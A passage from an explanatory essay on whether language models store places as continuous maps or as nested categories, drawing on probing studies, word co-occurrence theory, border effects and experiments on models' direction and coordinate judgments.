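Two-thirds of this sum is the same for every American city. Real embedding models combine words in more complicated ways, but the country name is still in every input. An axis from Japan to the United States could separate places on the two sides of the Pacific by country name alone. If half the places were on each side, this two-valued score would correlate with the places' order at 0.87, like the two-level neuron described earlier.

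The country name cannot be the only source of the order. Kendall's τ, another measure of rank agreement, is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It was 0.85 for the Pacific stretch, where a score that only separated the two sides would reach about 0.5. Country names also did not guarantee a good result, since τ was only 0.45 between Budapest and Tokyo, a stretch with many countries.

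In a separate test, Feuerstein and colleagues gave the model only the names of famous places around the world, such as "Stonehenge" and "Machu Picchu". The correlation was 0.80 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so a model can put places in roughly the right order around the world without seeing a country name. But landmarks spread around the world are mostly in different countries, so recognising the country of each would produce much of this result.

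A simple control for the longitude test would be to give the model only the country names and calculate the same correlations. A second would be to embed the city names alone and compare the order of places within the United States, where the country name could not have helped.

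## What word statistics predict: the map of US states and the tree of categories

Word vectors and language models both learn from which words occur together, so we can look for the origin of their maps in the text. If the names of two places occur together more often the closer the places are, the word counts contain a smooth map. If names occur together more often when the places share a country, and more often still when they share a province, the counts contain a tree of categories. In recent theoretical work, Karkada and colleagues derive the geometry of word vectors when co-occurrence depends on distance, and Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive it when co-occurrence depends on the words' positions in a tree.

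### From counts to components

Both theories start from the same table, which has a row and a column for every word. Let P_i be how frequent word i is, and P_ij how often words i and j occur near each other. The entry for the pair is

M(i, j) = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

The product P_i P_j is how often the two words would appear together by chance. The entry is 0 if they appear together that often and 1 if they appear together three times as often. It lies between −2 and 2 and is close to the logarithm of P_ij/(P_i P_j).

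Training a word-vector model such as Word2Vec approximately finds the eigenvectors of this table with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a list of numbers, one per word. If you replace each word's number with a weighted sum of all the numbers, using that word's row of the table as the weights, you get the same list multiplied by a constant, called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector becomes one principal component of the word vectors, with a size equal to the square root of its eigenvalue.

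A pattern becomes a large component when words that often occur together have similar numbers in the list, because the weighted sums are then large, and so is the eigenvalue. If their numbers alternate between positive and negative, the sums mostly cancel.

### Co-occurrence that depends on distance

Karkada and colleagues assume that M(i, j) depends only on how far apart i and j are on some scale, such as the calendar or a map. A pattern that varies slowly along the scale then gives nearby words similar numbers, so it becomes a large component. For evenly spaced words they prove that the components are sine and cosine waves. If M falls exponentially with distance, as e^(−d/σ), a wave with k radians per unit of distance has a size proportional to

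√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

Long waves have small k, so they are the first components. On a map, these components should change gradually from coast to coast or from north to south, and later ones should vary over shorter distances.

The theory fits months and years well, but its predictions for years are slightly off around the two world wars, where the smooth curve of word vectors has kinks. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that co-occurrence no longer depends only on the gap between two dates. A national border could disturb a map in a similar way.

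The pattern also doesn't depend on the words appearing together. Karkada and colleagues erased every co-occurrence between two months from the table, and the months still formed a circle, because words such as "ski" and "hurricane" go with particular seasons. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but number words did not restore it. They argue that geography should work the same way. If so, states could still be put in order using text that never mentions two of them together. Whether the result was smooth would depend on the other words. "Snow" presumably appears gradually less often with states further south, whereas "Midwestern" applies to some states and not to others.

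### The 48 contiguous states

States are unevenly spaced, so the formula for waves does not apply to them directly. Karkada and colleagues instead built an artificial table for the 48 contiguous US states and computed its eigenvectors numerically:

M(i, j) = 10 e^(−d/20)

Here d is roughly the distance between the centres of two states, in degrees of latitude. Co-occurrence therefore falls to 37% of its value every 20 degrees, or about 2,200 km, which is around half the width of the country. They chose both constants by eye and found that the patterns hardly depended on them. (The 10 cannot be a measured value, since no entry in a real table exceeds 2, but it changes only the sizes of the components and not their shapes.)

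They compared the artificial table's leading components with those from three sources: word vectors trained on English Wikipedia, a Google embedding model called EmbeddingGemma, and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They gave both Gemma models the words "The location of the US state" followed by the state's name. In all three, the leading components varied gradually across the country, much as in the artificial table. For Gemma 2 2B, they first had to discard the largest component, which mainly distinguished states with two-token names, such as West Virginia and New York.

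This is good evidence that word statistics alone can put the states in roughly the right places, but much weaker evidence that the arrangement is smooth. Karkada and colleagues judged the match by eye and did not compare it with a table built from regions. If co-occurrence between states depended only on their regions (West, Midwest, South or Northeast), the leading components would still separate one side of the country from the other, but in flat blocks with sudden steps. The researchers measured how co-occurrence falls with the interval between months and between years, but they assumed the curve for states. The experiment also treats each state as a single point, so it cannot show any order within a state.

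### How many components a map needs

Karkada and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly a linear probe can do when it sees only the first r components. The share of variance it leaves unexplained falls at least as fast as

r^(−1/D)

where D is the number of dimensions of the scale. To halve the limit, one needs about twice as many components on a line but four times as many on a map. The reason is that a probe has to build a straight ramp, such as latitude, by adding up waves. The error comes from the short waves it doesn't have, and there are many more waves of a given length on a map than on a line.

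Their formula guarantees an R² of 0.94 with 21 components for positions on a line and about 360 for positions on a map. The proof assumes an even grid whose opposite edges join, and they checked the rate only on the years 1900 to 2020. The formula could still explain why probes on Llama-2 gain accuracy gradually as they receive more components.

Categories could explain it too. Dividing an evenly filled square map into 16 equal squares and putting every place at the centre of its square leaves 1/16 of the variance unexplained, so R² is again 0.94. Separating 16 groups takes at most 15 components. The figure of 360 is a guarantee, and waves may need far fewer components. But a recognisable map from a few components is not evidence for waves over regions.

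### Co-occurrence that follows a tree

Nava and Wyart took their trees from WordNet, a database that links nouns by the relation "is a kind of". An owl is a kind of bird, a bird is a kind of animal, and an animal is a kind of organism. They measured the distance between two words by counting the links between them, and found that average co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with this distance. In their fitted curve, each further link cuts M to about 29% of its previous value.

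The proof concerns trees in which every word above the bottom level has two branches. If M depends only on the number of links between words, swapping the two branches under any word leaves M unchanged. If every word in one branch is then given a positive number, and its counterpart in the other branch the same number with a minus sign, the two branches' contributions to any word outside them cancel. The eigenvectors can therefore be chosen so that each one either depends only on a word's level in the tree or contrasts the two branches below a single word. As long as co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance, the leading contrasts between large branches have eigenvalues at least as large as the leading contrasts between smaller ones.

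In one example, "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" divides into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" divides into "bird" and "fish". The first component has the same sign for all seven words. The second separates plants from animals. The next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish.

Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on many trees of 15 words. They compared the leading components of the theoretical table with those of Word2Vec-style vectors and of Gemma 2B's output vectors, which the model uses to score possible next words. Both matched the theory much better than they did with the words shuffled. Output vectors are the same in every context, so this result does not directly concern the activations that researchers probe for maps.

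Nava and Wyart do not apply the theory to places. They list geographical location, along with the seasons, as a continuous attribute, citing the work of Karkada and colleagues. Extending the tree to continents, countries and cities is therefore a conjecture. The first components should separate continents, the next should separate countries within a continent, and the last should separate provinces or cities within a country. Such a tree contains no information about how countries are arranged, so swapping Portugal and Finland, with all their cities, would not change the table.

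### Four towns and a border

The two theories make similar predictions for distant places, which are usually in different countries, but different predictions near borders. For example, four towns might lie at equal intervals along a road, with a national border between the second and the third. In this example, M is 1 for each town with itself. If only distance matters, M halves with each interval, to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If only country matters, M is 0.5 for two towns in the same country and 0.25 for two towns in different countries. A third table averages the values from these two cases.

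The leading component below is the largest one after subtracting the average vector, scaled so that the first town is at 2. The other rows give squared distances between the towns' vectors, which equal 2 − 2M.

| | Distance only | Country only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading component, town by town | 2, 1, −1, −2 | 2, 2, −2, −2 | 2, 1.4, −1.4, −2 |
| First town to second | 1 | 1 | 1 |
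| Second town to third, across the border | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| First town to third | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

When only distance matters, the second town's vector is as close to that of the third town, across the border, as to that of the first, in its own country. When only country matters, the first and second towns' vectors are equally close to the third's, so the vectors don't indicate which town is at the border. When both matter, the vectors change gradually within each country and jump between countries.

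The leading component has its biggest step in the middle even when the border has no effect, because long waves are steepest near the centre of a scale and flatten towards its ends. Karkada and colleagues found the same distortion in square grids, where the vectors reproduced the centre accurately but not the edges. A step in a map is therefore evidence of a border effect only if it is larger than the step between places the same distance apart, in the same part of the map, with no border between them.

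### What counts of place names say about borders

Geographers have studied whether real text follows distance or borders by counting how often places are mentioned together. They usually fit a gravity model, in which this count rises with the size of the places and falls with a power of the distance between them. *Using toponym co-occurrences to measure relationships between places* applied one to the names of Dutch places in billions of web pages. *Extracting and Analyzing Semantic Relatedness between Cities Using News Articles* (2018) cites an earlier estimate of 0.2 for the power, which means that doubling the distance reduces co-occurrence by only 13%. The 2018 paper's own model leaves out pairs of cities that never appear in the same article. Many of those pairs are probably far apart, so leaving them out would make the effect of distance look weaker than it is.

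A fit to distance alone cannot separate the two theories, because it attributes any effect of borders to distance. Peris, Meijers and van Ham (2020), in *Information diffusion between Dutch cities*, fitted distance and borders together. They counted how often 31 local newspapers mentioned each of 312 Dutch towns in 24 million news items between 1869 and 1930. Mentions of one town in another town's newspaper are close to co-occurrence, but not identical to it.

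| Terms in the model | Power of distance | Same province | Same side of the Rhine and Meuse | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | −0.95 | | | 0.545 |
| Distance and province | −0.73 | 0.61 | | 0.552 |
| Distance, province and rivers | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.557 |

All three models also account for town size and differences between newspapers. Adding the two border terms reduces the estimated effect of distance by about a quarter, so part of the apparent effect of distance was due to the borders. If the model's logarithms are natural, a newspaper mentioned a town in its own province about 65% more often than a town of the same size, at the same distance, in another province. Crossing a provincial border reduced coverage as much as doubling the distance. The rivers, which also divide the mainly Catholic south from the mainly Protestant north, had a smaller effect.

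But adding the province borders to the model hardly improved its overall fit, and distance remained important. Peris and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between distance and borders, since towns in the same province are also close together. Dutch provinces are small and share a language, so a national border might well have a larger effect.

There is less evidence about national borders. Orsanigo, Bontorin and colleagues (2025), in *The geography of interest in international conversations on Twitter*, counted mentions of places in tweets from 2019 to 2022. Doubling the distance reduced mentions by about 4% between European countries, 19% between South American countries and 23% between US states. These estimates allow for migration, which tends to be higher between neighbours, so the full effect of distance is probably larger. A shared language or language family increased mentions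 in both Europe and South America. People in each country mostly mentioned places inside it, but the study's model compares only pairs of different countries, so it doesn't estimate the effect of the border itself.

In *The Effect of Space-Language Bias on Toponym Co-occurence Derived Networks*, Nijman (2022) studied 151 European cities in the English and French editions of Wikipedia. Pairs of English-speaking cities tended to occur together in the English edition more than a gravity model predicts, as did pairs of French-speaking cities in the French edition. Word vectors trained mainly on English text might therefore separate Britain and Ireland from the continent more sharply than the distances suggest.

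These studies suggest that real text resembles the mixed table for the four towns, with a gradual decline and some steps. None of them estimates, for cities worldwide, how much more often two cities in the same country occur together than two cities equally far apart in different countries. That figure would be fairly easy to calculate from Wikipedia, and it would predict how large the jumps at national borders should be.

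Karkada and colleagues analyse words that have both a season and some unrelated yes/no attributes, and prove that the two kinds of information end up in separate components. Their proof requires every combination of season and attribute to occur. It does not apply to places, because a place's country depends on its position. One component can therefore contain both a gradual change with position and a jump at a border, which makes it harder to remove country from a representation without also removing some of the continuous map.

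### A mesh of reference points

Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that a model has a mesh of reference points and locates a place by combining the nearest ones, an idea that lies between the two theories. They expect larger models to have more reference points, finer levels such as neighbourhoods within cities, and a more accurate position for each name. They also suggest examining a model at several stages of training to see whether separate features for being in particular places form a coherent geometry suddenly or gradually.

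To see how the mesh relates to coordinates, take a single level and write the activation for place x as

a(x) = Σ s_k(x) v_k

Here v_k is the direction for reference point k, and the shares s_k(x) add up to 1. A probe built from these directions in the same way as from country labels, with φ_k now the latitude of reference point k, returns Σ s_k(x) φ_k. For example, if two reference points are at latitudes 40 and 44, a town with shares of 70% and 30% comes out at 41.2. The probe recovers latitude exactly if this weighted average equals the true latitude for every town.

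A linear probe on an ordinary test set then cannot distinguish the mesh from a model with one direction for latitude. Even a mesh whose shares are all 0 or 1, which is only a set of categories, looks the same as coordinates in practice when the regions are much smaller than the probe's errors. Llama-2-7B's median error is 758 km, so regions 100 km across would not be visible on its map.

Leaving a continent out of the training data does distinguish the mesh from a single latitude direction, because the data then contain no places near that continent's reference points and the probe cannot learn their weights. A mesh whose shares vary smoothly would fail this test for much the same reason as a set of country labels would.

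### Why failure on an unseen continent does not settle the matter

A map without reference points can also fail if it is curved. Suppose the activations contain just two numbers, the sine and cosine of a town's longitude, for towns spread evenly between 90° west and 90° east. The towns then lie along a half circle in order of longitude, with no categories. A probe fitted to all of them has an R² of 0.99.

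A probe fitted only to the western half accounts for 99.9% of the variance there, but it predicts 16° east for a town at 45° east and 2° west for a town at 90° east. It fails in the east because the curve turns away from the straight direction that best fits the western part.

The theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts a curve with many more bends, since each shorter wave adds another. For a line on which M falls as e^(−d/σ), one can work out exactly what a probe will do outside its training data. If the vectors keep every component and the penalty on large weights is tiny, a place at distance d beyond the last training place gets the prediction

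ŷ = y_edge · e^(−d/σ)

where y_edge is the position of that last place, measured from the training average. Take a σ of 2,200 km, as in the table for US states, and a last training place 1,000 km from the average. A place 2,200 km further out should be at 3,200 km, but the probe puts it at 370 km. A place 6,600 km further out lands at 50 km, almost on the average.

The nearer place is predicted in the right direction but much too close to the centre. In Gurnee and Tegmark's test, predictions for unseen countries were also in the right direction but in the wrong place, and Llama-2-7B's predictions for unseen continents were little better than the training average. Either a smooth map with no country features or a set of nested categories could therefore produce both results.

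The problem remains on a round Earth. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to points on a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two points, the components are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. One group of three gives the point's position on an ordinary globe. Further groups of five, seven and so on vary more quickly over the surface. Storan and colleagues found such groups, in the predicted order, in the activations for celestial objects in five of the seven language models they examined. A probe that used only the group of three would extend correctly to an unseen continent. But over a limited part of the sphere, other combinations of components can fit the coordinates almost as well, and the probe's training data don't rule them out.

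Leaving out countries that have neighbours on all sides would be a better test. If the training data on the same line had a 1,000 km gap with places on both sides, the probe would give a place 250 km into the gap a weight of 74% on the near edge and 24% on the far one, close to the exact values of 75% and 25%. A smooth map should therefore put an unseen Austria close to its true position, but not an unseen New Zealand. A tree of continents and countries would put Austria, Portugal and Finland all near the European average. Gurnee and Tegmark report one average error for all the countries they left out, so we can't tell from it whether the surrounded countries did better than those at the edge of the map.

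## Inside one country or one city

Every place within a single country has the same country label, so a probe can't use that label to tell places apart. It can use states or provinces instead, or boroughs within a city. A map of a country or city is therefore evidence of continuous position only if it contains more detail than these subdivisions would supply.

### The United States and New York

Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted probes to 29,997 places in the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C., and to 19,838 places in New York City. The US places include cities, counties, ZIP codes, colleges and natural features. The New York places come from the city government's list of points of interest, such as schools, churches, bridges and public housing. Each pair of proximity errors in the table gives the error with the place's state or borough included in the training data, then with it left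 out.

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, R² | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| United States, proximity error | 0.144 / 0.192 | 0.144 / 0.189 | 0.121 / 0.188 |
| New York, R² | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| New York, proximity error | 0.331 / 0.473 | 0.319 / 0.470 | 0.262 / 0.433 |

An R² of 0.799 implies a correlation of about 0.9 between true and predicted positions within the United States. The world probe on the same 7B model had within-country correlations of only 0.35 and 0.23. The two sets of places differ, but a gap this large is further evidence that the world probe misses much of the local order in the activations.

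State labels alone would probably score higher still. Suppose places lie evenly across the 48 states. The average place is then in a state of about 255,000 km², because large states contain more of the places. If that state is a square, its places have a standard deviation of √(255,000/12), or about 146 km, in each direction. The whole country is roughly a rectangle of 4,300 km by 1,860 km, which gives standard deviations of 1,240 km from east to west and 540 km from north to south. A predictor that knows each place's state would therefore score

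1 − (146/1,240)² ≈ 0.99 for longitude and 1 − (146/540)² ≈ 0.93 for latitude

The average is 0.96. This figure assumes square states and evenly spread places, but those simplifications are unlikely to explain the gap between 0.96 and the 70B model's 0.864. A predictor could match the 70B model by recognising the state of 90% of the places and guessing the national average for the rest.

Some of the names also make the state easy to recognise. ZIP codes are nested categories. The first digit stands for a group of states, from 0 in the Northeast to 9 on the Pacific coast, and the next two narrow down the area. A probe that decodes these digits from the activation could place a ZIP code fairly well even if the model has learned nothing else about it.

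Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the 70B model's predictions for the United States, coloured each point by its true state, and enlarged each state's median prediction. The medians show how the probe arranges the states, but it could have learned that arrangement from state labels. Clusters of one colour are weak evidence for categories, since places in the same state would also lie together on a perfectly continuous map. Gaps or jumps at state borders would be better evidence, but the errors are probably too large for them to be visible. With the spreads estimated above, an R² of 0.864 means a root-mean-square error of about 460 km from east to west, three times the spread of places within a typical state. Neighbouring states should therefore overlap heavily on the plot, unless a small minority of very bad predictions causes most of the error.

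Nobody appears to have published a state-mean baseline for the US map or a borough-mean baseline for New York. Barenholtz left both datasets out of the reanalysis. Gurnee and Tegmark have released their data and code, and they needed to label each place with its state or borough to run the tests that left out whole states and boroughs. Anyone could use these labels to repeat Barenholtz's country tests with states or boroughs.

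### Leaving out a state or a borough

When Gurnee and Tegmark left whole states out of the probe's training data, the 70B model's proximity error rose from 0.121 to 0.188, a smaller increase than for countries, where the error more than doubled. If the activations contained only a separate label for each state, the probe would place an unseen state near the national average, with an error of around 0.3. The activations must therefore contain something that states share. As with countries, predictions for unseen states were usually in the right direction but not in the right place.

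Activations that encode only a few broad regions would be enough to produce an error of 0.188. Suppose they encode only which quarter of the country a place is in, with 12 states in each quarter. If a probe puts every place at the centre of its quarter, the average proximity error is about 0.125. Leaving out one of the 12 states moves the learned centre away from that state and raises the error to about 0.15. A smooth map could also explain the result, since most states have neighbours on several sides and the probe can interpolate between them.

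The 70B model has almost no advantage over the 7B model on states missing from the probe's training data, where the error is 0.188 for the 70B model and 0.192 for the 7B. When the training data include other places in the same state, the error falls from 0.144 for the 7B model to 0.121 for the 70B. We would expect this difference if larger models mainly recognise states more reliably, although a finer continuous map might also need local examples before a probe could read it.

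The results for New York are much worse. When a whole borough was left out, the 70B model's error was 0.433, and guessing the average position of the other four boroughs might do as well. That guess would have an error of about 0.45 for a city shaped like a line and cut into five equal boroughs, and about 0.39 for a disc cut into five equal slices. Leaving out one borough of five is a severe test, much like leaving out a continent, so failing it doesn't rule out a continuous map.

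However, the ordinary New York scores don't require a continuous map either. Five compact boroughs of equal size would account for roughly 80% of the variance in position, so a probe could reach the 70B model's R² of 0.359 by recognising the borough for 45% of the names. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected low scores because most of the places are obscure. They noted that the 70B model improved on the smaller models more for New York than for any other dataset, and suggested that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

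A network with the architecture of GPT-2 XL, trained on routes through Manhattan rather than text, does have such a map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) found a separate feature in it for nearly every intersection. To test how the features connect, the researchers added one intersection's feature to the activations and fed in a legal move. For 76.6% of the streets they tested, the feature that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection. So a network can label every place separately and still have an accurate map, because the map also lies in the connections between the labels. The features also encode Manhattan's layout, but they cluster by which moves are legal from each intersection, so two similar features need not belong to neighbouring intersections.

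### The outline of France

Decoupes and Guille (2026), in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, tested models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on the 1,000 most populous municipalities in metropolitan France. They asked the models for coordinates instead of using a probe, then drew the country's outline by joining the positions given for its border towns. Mistral-Small-24B had the lowest average error, 87 km over all the towns with usable answers, while the outline from Mistral-7B was badly distorted.

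An average error of 87 km is good, but a model could achieve it by knowing little more than which region each town is in. Metropolitan France has 13 administrative regions with an average area of about 42,000 km². Placing every town at the centre of its region would give an average error of about 77 km, by the disc formula used earlier for the Llama-3 globe. Mistral-Small-24B may still locate most towns much more precisely than that, since a few very large errors could account for most of the average.

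Decoupes and Guille traced the worst distortions in Mistral-7B's outline to negative longitudes. Some Mistral and Llama models tended to give towns west of the Greenwich meridian an eastern longitude, which reflects western France across the meridian. Brest, at about 4.5° west, would land at 4.5° east, some 660 km away in Champagne. This error reveals little about how a model arranges places, because only the sign of the longitude is wrong. It also doesn't affect every answer, since Decoupes and Guille quote one in which Mistral-7B correctly places La Rochelle west of Greenwich.

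An earlier version of the study, *Étude des déterminants impactant la qualité de l’information géographique chez les LLMs* (2025), reported that some Mistral models gave the same coordinates to several neighbouring towns, so their answers fell on a grid. This grid probably came from the program that read the answers, although it looked like direct evidence of categories. The 2026 version no longer mentions the grid, but it describes a fault in the program that could cut off the smaller models' coordinates at whole degrees. In France, this would produce a grid with points about 111 km apart from north to south and 75 km from east to west.

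Decoupes and Guille also fitted linear probes to each model's final layer, using 100 towns for training and the other 900 for testing. The small training set is an advantage here because many of metropolitan France's 96 departments have no training town, so the probe can't learn a separate position for each. It could still learn the positions of the 13 regions. Decoupes and Guille plotted the errors but gave no averages to compare with the 77 km.

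The probes did better on larger models, at least up to 32 billion parameters. They also did much better when the prompt asked where the town was than when it contained only the town's name. Gurnee and Tegmark had found that such questions made almost no difference, but they probed a layer 60% of the way through the model. The final layer mainly predicts the next word, so it may contain a town's location only when the next words are likely to be about location.

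### Features for regions and scattered cities

Researchers fit probes to the coordinates of places. In *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero instead checked whether Mistral-7B-Instruct computes similar values for the names of nearby places. They used 6,294 populated places in the United Kingdom, 9,959 in Italy, and 4,090 in New York, New Jersey, Connecticut and Pennsylvania.

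Each prompt included a region (one of the four countries of the United Kingdom, an Italian province or a US state) to distinguish places with the same name. The activations were then averaged over the whole prompt, so the word "Wales" contributes directly to the result for every Welsh town, and a feature that is active all over Wales may reflect only that word.

About 15% of the individual units in the three layers examined had strong spatial patterns. In some of these units, values changed gradually from the north of Italy to the south, although the prompts named only provinces. This may reflect continuous position, but a unit with one value per province would also appear to change gradually on a map of the whole country, because Italy has more than a hundred provinces.

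De Sabbata and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to break the averaged activations into features. About 154 of its 32,768 features were active for at least one of the places (the other 99.53% never were), and 67 of those 154, more than 40%, had strong spatial patterns.

One of the features they describe covers Wales, which is named in the prompts. Another covers all of southern Italy, which isn't. A third is active around both Venice and Liverpool, for no obvious reason. A fourth is active for large cities, including New York, Pittsburgh, London and Milan, so it encodes a type of place rather than a location.

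The feature for southern Italy is the most interesting of these, because the model must have combined many provinces into a larger area. It has high values in the south and low values in the centre and north, as a category would. But this autoencoder sets weak features to zero, so it could also make a gradual change from north to south look like a patch with an edge. Bhalla and colleagues described this ambiguity. The Italian data contain about 90 towns per province, which is enough to subtract the province averages and test what order remains.

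*From Directions to Regions* (2026) gives an example of finer structure inside a category in Llama-3.1-8B. The method finds clusters of activations and the main directions of variation within each. The centre of one cluster promotes the names of US cities from Honolulu to Newark. One direction within the cluster promotes names from a much smaller area, such as Hartford, Stamford and Brooklyn. This direction might be part of a continuous map or a smaller category for the cities around New York.

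### What fine-tuning adds in Los Angeles and London

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, reversed the usual task by giving models a location and asking for a description. They extracted more than 220,000 descriptions per city from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. Each description, such as "three blocks from the nearest beach", had its coordinates attached. They divided Los Angeles into cells about 550 metres across and London into cells about 1.2 km across, and kept a random fifth of the cells out of training.

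Chu and colleagues scored the models' descriptions with BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning and is 1 for a perfect match. Before any fine-tuning (further training on this task), gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B scored lower than descriptions picked at random from the training data. Gemma-4-12B matched the random descriptions in Los Angeles (0.44) and scored slightly higher than them in London (0.50 against 0.47). Chu and colleagues concluded that the models had limited knowledge of the two cities. But the random descriptions had an advantage because they were written in the right style. The models may also know a lot about Santa Monica but be unable to connect it with a pair of coordinates.

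Chu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models with different ways of writing a location. "Text" is the coordinates as ordinary digits, and "Grid" is an identifier for the cell. "Geohash" is a string in which each character narrows down the area, so it is a set of nested categories. "Continuous" is a list of 144 numbers calculated from the coordinates, and nearby places have similar numbers. The table gives BERTScores for cells left out of training, with Los Angeles first. A baseline that copied the descriptions of the four nearest training locations scored 0.521 and 0.531.

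| | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.492 / 0.508 | 0.493 / 0.524 | 0.489 / 0.522 |
| Geohash | 0.532 / 0.535 | 0.539 / 0.543 | 0.544 / 0.543 |
| Text | 0.533 / 0.552 | 0.535 / 0.558 | 0.542 / 0.560 |
| Continuous | 0.552 / 0.561 | 0.543 / 0.561 | 0.545 / 0.562 |

The grid identifiers behave like the isolated country labels on the world map. They work well for cells in the training data, where Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.559 in Los Angeles with identifiers and 0.562 with text coordinates. For a new cell, the identifier doesn't indicate which cells are nearby, and the models do worse than copying the neighbours. They still score about 0.05 higher than random descriptions. That part of the gain from fine-tuning can't come from knowing where the cell is, so it presumably comes from learning what listings in the city usually mention.

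Continuous codes scored higher than text coordinates on unseen cells in all six comparisons, but by only 0.002 to 0.020. Chu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once per code, so chance could explain the smaller differences. The advantage was clearer far from the training data. In the most distant fifth of the unseen locations, the continuous code alone scored highest in five of the six cases, and a combination of text and continuous codes scored highest in the sixth.

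They also fitted small neural networks to predict coordinates from the models' activations for the descriptions. The errors were lower after fine-tuning, but the descriptions came from the fine-tuning data, so some of the improvement may come from the models memorizing those examples.

A test on seven unseen locations in Los Angeles avoids this problem, though it is very small. Chu and colleagues had Gemma-4-12B complete a sentence giving each location's distance to the city's main airport. The true distances ranged from 1.3 to 21.3 miles. Before fine-tuning, the model's answers ranged from 14.1 miles, for the closest location, to 23.1. After fine-tuning with the continuous code, they ranged from 2.5 to 25 miles and mostly rose with the true distance.

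To see how the models arranged each city, Chu and colleagues took activations for points spread evenly across it, sorted them into ten clusters without using the coordinates, and mapped the clusters. Before fine-tuning, the clusters were scattered almost at random, apart from faint bands that probably came from the digits in the coordinates. After fine-tuning with the continuous code, they formed compact areas. Much of this compactness came from the code, which forms compact clusters even before a language model processes it. But the code's clusters are regular blocks that don't follow the coastline, whereas the fine-tuned models grouped the coast around Santa Monica with the coast around Long Beach, about 40 km away. The models must have learned this grouping from the descriptions, and it reflects what the two areas have in common more than where they are.

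## What models say about directions and coordinates

Fitting a probe requires a model's activations, which companies rarely release for their commercial models. But anyone can ask a model which direction one place is from another, and psychologists had already used such questions to study whether people remember places by position or by region. Stevens and Coupe (1978), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations*, found that people make large errors about the direction between places in different states or countries. Reno is north-west of San Diego, but most people placed it north-east, the mistake that Louwerse and Zwaan cited.

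Stevens and Coupe proposed that memory directly stores the relation between two places only if both belong to the same larger unit. Someone who knows that San Diego is in California, Reno is in Nevada and Nevada is east of California has to combine these facts, and wrongly concludes that Reno is east of San Diego. A language model that makes the same mistake might also be locating cities by their states. But someone with a fair memory of where both cities are can also make this mistake.

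### Estimates pulled towards a centre

Huttenlocher, Hedges and Duncan (1991) asked people to report the position of a dot in a circle. The participants divided the circle into quadrants without being told to, and they put the dots too close to a central point in each quadrant. In the category adjustment model, which explains this, an estimate E is a weighted average of the memory M of a particular dot and the centre C of its category:

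E = λM + (1 − λ)C

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when the memory is less precise. If memories have random errors with variance σ_M², and true positions have variance σ_P² around the category's centre, the average squared error is smallest when

λ = σ_P² / (σ_P² + σ_M²)

The pull towards the centre biases the estimates but makes them more accurate on average.

The model can be applied to the longitudes of cities. San Diego is at about 117.2° west and Reno at 119.8°, while the centres of California and Nevada are at about 119.5° and 116.6°. Suppose that cities in each state have a standard deviation of 2.5 degrees around the centre, and that memories of a city's longitude have a typical error of 3 degrees. Then λ is about 0.4, and the average estimates are

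San Diego: 0.4 × 117.2 + 0.6 × 119.5 ≈ 118.6° west

Reno: 0.4 × 119.8 + 0.6 × 116.6 ≈ 117.9° west

Reno ends up east of San Diego, even though the memories of both cities are correct on average. The order would be correct only if the weight on memory exceeded 0.53.

The average estimates keep the cities within California in the correct order. Fresno, at 119.8° west, gets an average estimate of 119.6°, which is correctly west of San Diego. These average estimates shrink all distances between Californian cities to 40% of their true size, but their within-state correlation is exactly 1. Predictions pulled towards a centroid therefore do not show that position is absent. It is absent only if λ is zero, and the estimates then put the cities of a state in no particular order.

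A pull towards the centre can occur without a stored centre. Sampaio and Wang (2018) describe a second possible mechanism, in which people have an unbiased memory of a location but exclude positions outside the category's boundary. Reno, Nevada, is only about 0.2 degrees from California. If someone's memory of its longitude is uncertain by 3 degrees, nearly half of the positions compatible with that memory are in California. If they exclude those positions because they know Reno is in Nevada, their average estimate moves about 2 degrees east.

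### City directions from GPT-4 and Llama-2

Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, put questions of this kind to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 70B. They asked for the direction between 14 pairs of cities, ten times per pair, and the expected answer was always one of the four diagonal directions. They predicted that the position of the larger units would mislead the models in seven of the pairs. The table gives the number of correct answers out of ten for each of those seven.

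| Pair | Correct direction | Usual wrong answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego to Reno | north-west | north-east | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Wilmington, Delaware, to Philadelphia | north-east | north-west | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Memphis to Milwaukee | north-east | north-west | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Tijuana to San Antonio | south-east | north-east | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Portland, Oregon, to Toronto | south-east | north-east | 0 | 0 | 0 |
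| Monaco to Chicago | south-west | north-west | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rome to Philadelphia | south-west | north-west | 0 | 0 | 0 |

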